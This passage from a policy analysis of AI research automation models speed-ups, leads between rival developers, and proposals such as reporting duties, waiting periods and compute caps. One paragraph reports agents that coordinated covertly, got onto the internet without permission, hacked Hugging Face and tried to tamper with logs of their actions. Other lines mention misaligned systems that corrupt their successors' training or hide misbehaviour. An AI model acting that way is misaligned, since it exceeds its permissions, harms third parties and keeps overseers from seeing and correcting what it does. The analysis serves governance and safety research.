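Greenblatt's conversion is a guess about 6 orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested whether it can be scaled down in this way. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of S. In the base case, S rises about 33,000-fold, which should be as useful as having 33,000 times as many researchers. The extra copies and speed account for only a 20- to 30-fold gain, so the improvement in quality would have to be worth another factor of a thousand or more. Cleverer researchers may be that valuable, but if they aren't, two doublings of S for each doubling of training efficiency is too many.

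### Time to adapt

Chan and colleagues attribute much of the danger of rapid AI progress to society having less time to steer away from dangerous capabilities and to adapt to the ones that arrive. The problem is worst where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders might both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

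None of this requires r to be above 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. The base case is milder, and how much it matters depends on how long people need to respond. The next table shows how much software improves while people respond, if they start on the day of full automation.

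| Length of the response | Software progress meanwhile, in time at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 3 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 5.7 years |

The argument about adaptation time is therefore strongest for work that takes weeks or months, such as testing a new model or fixing security flaws. It is weaker for retraining workers or rewriting laws, since software progress over five years would be only slightly greater than normal if compute stayed fixed, though much greater if compute kept growing. But slow institutions would respond only after the most dangerous period had passed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that rapid progress could push governments into hasty decisions, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, although it might also spur useful reforms.

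Automating research carries some risks at any pace of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks to do in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

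Automation could also make supervision easier, because AI systems leave detailed logs and people can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. But a front-loaded speed-up would produce the most new work to check in the first weeks, when staff had the least experience of checking it.

### The case against alarm

A speed-up that fades is less dangerous than a runaway one because people who fall behind get a chance to catch up as progress slows. Chan and colleagues list other reasons to be less worried. AI might surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general. Even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators before they could change much outside AI. AI could also speed up safety research, and competitors could gain the same capabilities soon enough to keep any one company or country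 in check.

The total gain may also be tiny. If compute limits research as severely as ρ = −0.5 implies, the whole speed-up adds 0.7 OOMs of S, or less than 0.4 OOMs of training efficiency. By Greenblatt's conversion, that is equivalent to 1.5 times as many copies, each 8% faster, a change hardly anyone outside the company would notice.

That last argument is good evidence against a sudden leap in capability, but it doesn't remove the risk from the labour jump. Although a shortage of compute for experiments would keep a thousandfold larger workforce from speeding up AI research very much, the developer could still use that workforce for tasks that need few large experiments, such as searching other people's software for security flaws.

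Safety research may also not keep up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Researchers can easily recognise a faster model, but if a system hides its misbehaviour, they can't easily tell whether it has become safer.

### Two developers three months apart

Ord expects faster progress to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes all. Below the threshold, the gap widens and then closes again. Suppose two developers have the same amount of compute and follow the base case, but one fully automates its research three months after the other:

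| Months since the leader automated | Gap in S | The gap in months of normal software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 OOMs | 3 |
| 3 (the follower automates) | 1.6 OOMs | 16 |
| 6 | 0.9 OOMs | 9 |
| 9 | 0.6 OOMs | 6 |
| 15 | 0.4 OOMs | 4 |

These gaps follow from the growth law, and no published simulation reports them. The follower is always three months behind, so once it automates, the gap equals the progress the leader made in the previous three months. When the follower automates, its software starts improving at eight times the old pace, but by then the leader has slowed to 3.8 times.

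The largest gap, 1.6 OOMs of S, corresponds to 0.8 OOMs of training efficiency. By Greenblatt's conversion, the leader would then have about two and a half times as many AI researchers as the follower, each 20% faster and somewhat more capable. The leader's advantage would be far larger until the follower automated, because the follower would still be relying on people.

If r stayed above 1, the gap would keep growing. At a constant r of 1.2, for example, the gap would grow from 2.8 OOMs of S when the follower automated AI research to 4.2 OOMs three months later. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, where r soon falls below 1, the gap would peak at about 3 OOMs of S and then shrink.

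Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute" everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, and rivals might strike first to prevent this. A lead that fades by itself is less likely to become permanent dominance, but it gives the leader a reason to use its advantage before it disappears, and rivals may fear that it will do so. Whether a temporary lead makes a race safer depends on how much harm the leader could do in a few months.

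An advantage in compute lasts much longer than a head start. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. If two developers in the base case automated AI research on the same day, and one had nine times the other's compute, the software of the one with more compute would improve 3.7 times as fast at first. That developer would be 2.5 OOMs of S ahead after a year, and the gap would keep growing slowly towards 2.9. This comparison treats each country as a single developer, which favours the United States if its companies keep their chips to themselves while China pools its own. Parrack considers this objection.

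### Telling a fading speed-up from a runaway

Governments would respond differently to a speed-up that was about to fade than to one that was about to keep accelerating, but the two look much alike at first. The comparison below keeps the initial speed-up at 8 and the parallel-labour exponent at 0.3. Only r differs between cases, and it stays constant within each one.

| | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
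| First doubling of S | 12 days | 11 days |
| 32-fold gain in S | 2.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 1,000-fold gain in S | 8 months | 3 months |
| Pace after one month, compared with the old pace | 5.8 times | 8.8 times |
| Pace after three months | 3.8 times | 11 times |

It is hard to tell from the size of the early gains whether r is above the self-acceleration threshold, because nobody knows the initial speed-up in advance. A 32-fold gain in 1.7 months could mean that r is 1.2 and software started improving at 8 times the old pace, or equally that r is 0.6 and it started at 13 times the old pace. Only the change in pace distinguishes the two cases, and it takes about two months for one pace to be twice the other. Even with a year of benchmark scores, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated had a confidence interval whose top was almost twice its bottom.

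Acceleration is an unreliable sign of an explosion too, because research speeds up as AI gradually takes it over, even when r is far below 1. Ord also warns that short-term measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later. He treats returns above 1 as limited evidence of an explosion and recommends watching how they change over time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, several of which would help an outsider estimate r:

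- how much less compute developers need each year, for training and for running models, to reach a given level of performance
- how a company divides its compute among different research activities
- how much of its research budget goes to compute instead of staff
- how many researchers it employs, and how they spend their time

Compute efficiency is the most useful of these for telling a fading speed-up from a runaway one, but the paper defines it as a year-on-year change. In the base case, an annual figure would show only that training had become about 70 times as efficient. Monthly figures would also show that most of the gain came in the first few months. Compute efficiency is also missing from the four metrics that the paper singles out for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of compute,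 and the share of spending that goes to compute. Those four would show how far automation had gone, but not whether its effects were fading.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they split their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running automated researchers. With those figures, analysts could estimate how well labour substitutes for compute, and therefore how low the ceiling on the speed-up is. Companies could start reporting before full automation, while there is still time to learn from the figures.

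### Reporting duties and speed limits

Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules do little to reveal automated research because they either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI research depends on such audits, since a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips.

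Reporting frequency matters because the speed-up is front-loaded. In the base case, more than a third of the 15 software doublings happen in the first three months, so a quarterly report would arrive after much of the speed-up was over, and an annual report would arrive after nearly all of it.

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. In the base case, a rule that kept software from improving at more than twice its old pace would reduce the first year's progress from 3.1 to 2.0 years' worth, and a 1,000-fold gain in S would take 15 months instead of 8. After that, the developer could no longer go faster than the limit anyway. Software would still gain 4.5 OOMs of S before the old pace returned, but over 26 months instead of 19. If r were 1.2, the first 1,000-fold gain would also take 15 months under the rule, which would then continue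 to restrain runaway progress. A regulator could set such a limit without knowing r, and would learn something about r from whether developers kept reaching it.

The practical obstacle is deciding what to limit. Ord notes that chess programs improve steadily when measured by Elo ratings, the standard scale for chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A limit on AI capabilities could likewise be strict on one scale and lax on another. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

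### Waiting periods and compute caps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a different kind of speed limit. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day version.

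*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of a waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Gould and Bostock tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

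The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

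Anthropic has also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland puts the postponement at six weeks and estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start with better algorithms and make up most of the lost time.

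A different proposal would limit how much compute companies use for capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, this research uses 64% of compute.

The growth law shows how these measures would affect a speed-up that fades. The figures below are calculated for the base case, not taken from the proposals. They assume that each measure is in force from the day of full automation and that the waits apply to every software improvement.

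| Measure | Software progress in the first year, in years at the old pace | Time to a 1,000-fold gain in S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 8 months |
| 14-day wait | 2.9 | 9 months |
| 60-day wait | 2.6 | 11 months |
| 90-day wait | 2.4 | 13 months |
| Limit of twice the old pace | 2.0 | 15 months |
| Compute cap of 15%, down from 64% | 1.9 | 19 months |

Waiting periods do relatively little here because they weaken the feedback loop without reducing the labour jump. The estimates also overstate their effect, because Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so developers could still immediately use better tools or more efficient ways to run the old model. A wait before the first fully automated researchers start work would probably be the most valuable, since it would postpone the labour jump itself.

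A compute cap works immediately, because it reduces the number of both AI researchers and experiments. It also lowers the total gain before the old pace returns, from 4.5 to 2.6 OOMs of S (from 2.3 to 1.3 OOMs of training efficiency), while a speed limit only spreads the same gain over more time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) also conclude that caps slow progress at once, while delays in using new models bring more benefit later. They would prefer both.

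The best schedule for delaying internal deployment depends on whether r is above or below the threshold. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule under which a developer files a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then uses the model only for safety tests until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. Lengthening the wait over time would suit a runaway, but in a speed-up that fades, progress is fastest at the start, so the wait would be shortest when delay was most valuable.

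Slower progress is useful only if people use the extra time well. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Also cutting capabilities research reduces the risk by at most one more percentage point. This supports devoting more compute to safety early even without a slowdown, but the starting risks are assumptions, and the result depends on how quickly safety research becomes effective.

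### How much delay would be enough

Amodei's critics mostly think he is asking for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control of AI, waiting 14 days for each would delay that loss by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland welcomes longer waits but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the premise that careful work can make the risks very small, and says Amodei asserts it without argument.

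Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are so great. Chan and colleagues expect rapid progress to bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a delay would postpone those cures. However, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

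According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei believes an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but they point out that his waiting periods would not provide that time. Below the threshold, software in the base case is never more than 2.2 years ahead of the old trend, so a delay of about that length would cancel the whole lead. If AI is already advancing too fast for safety research, as Häggström and Lifland believe, returning to the old trend would not be enough.

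The strength of the feedback also affects how much a company loses by slowing down alone. A developer with a three-month lead would lose all of it if it waited 90 days and its rival did not. In a runaway, it could then lose the race. In the base case, one year after the follower automates, a three-month lead amounts to only 0.4 OOMs of S, or about four months of normal software progress. A company that expects its speed-up to fade therefore has less to lose from waiting than one that expects a runaway, but it would have to decide before it could tell which case it was in.
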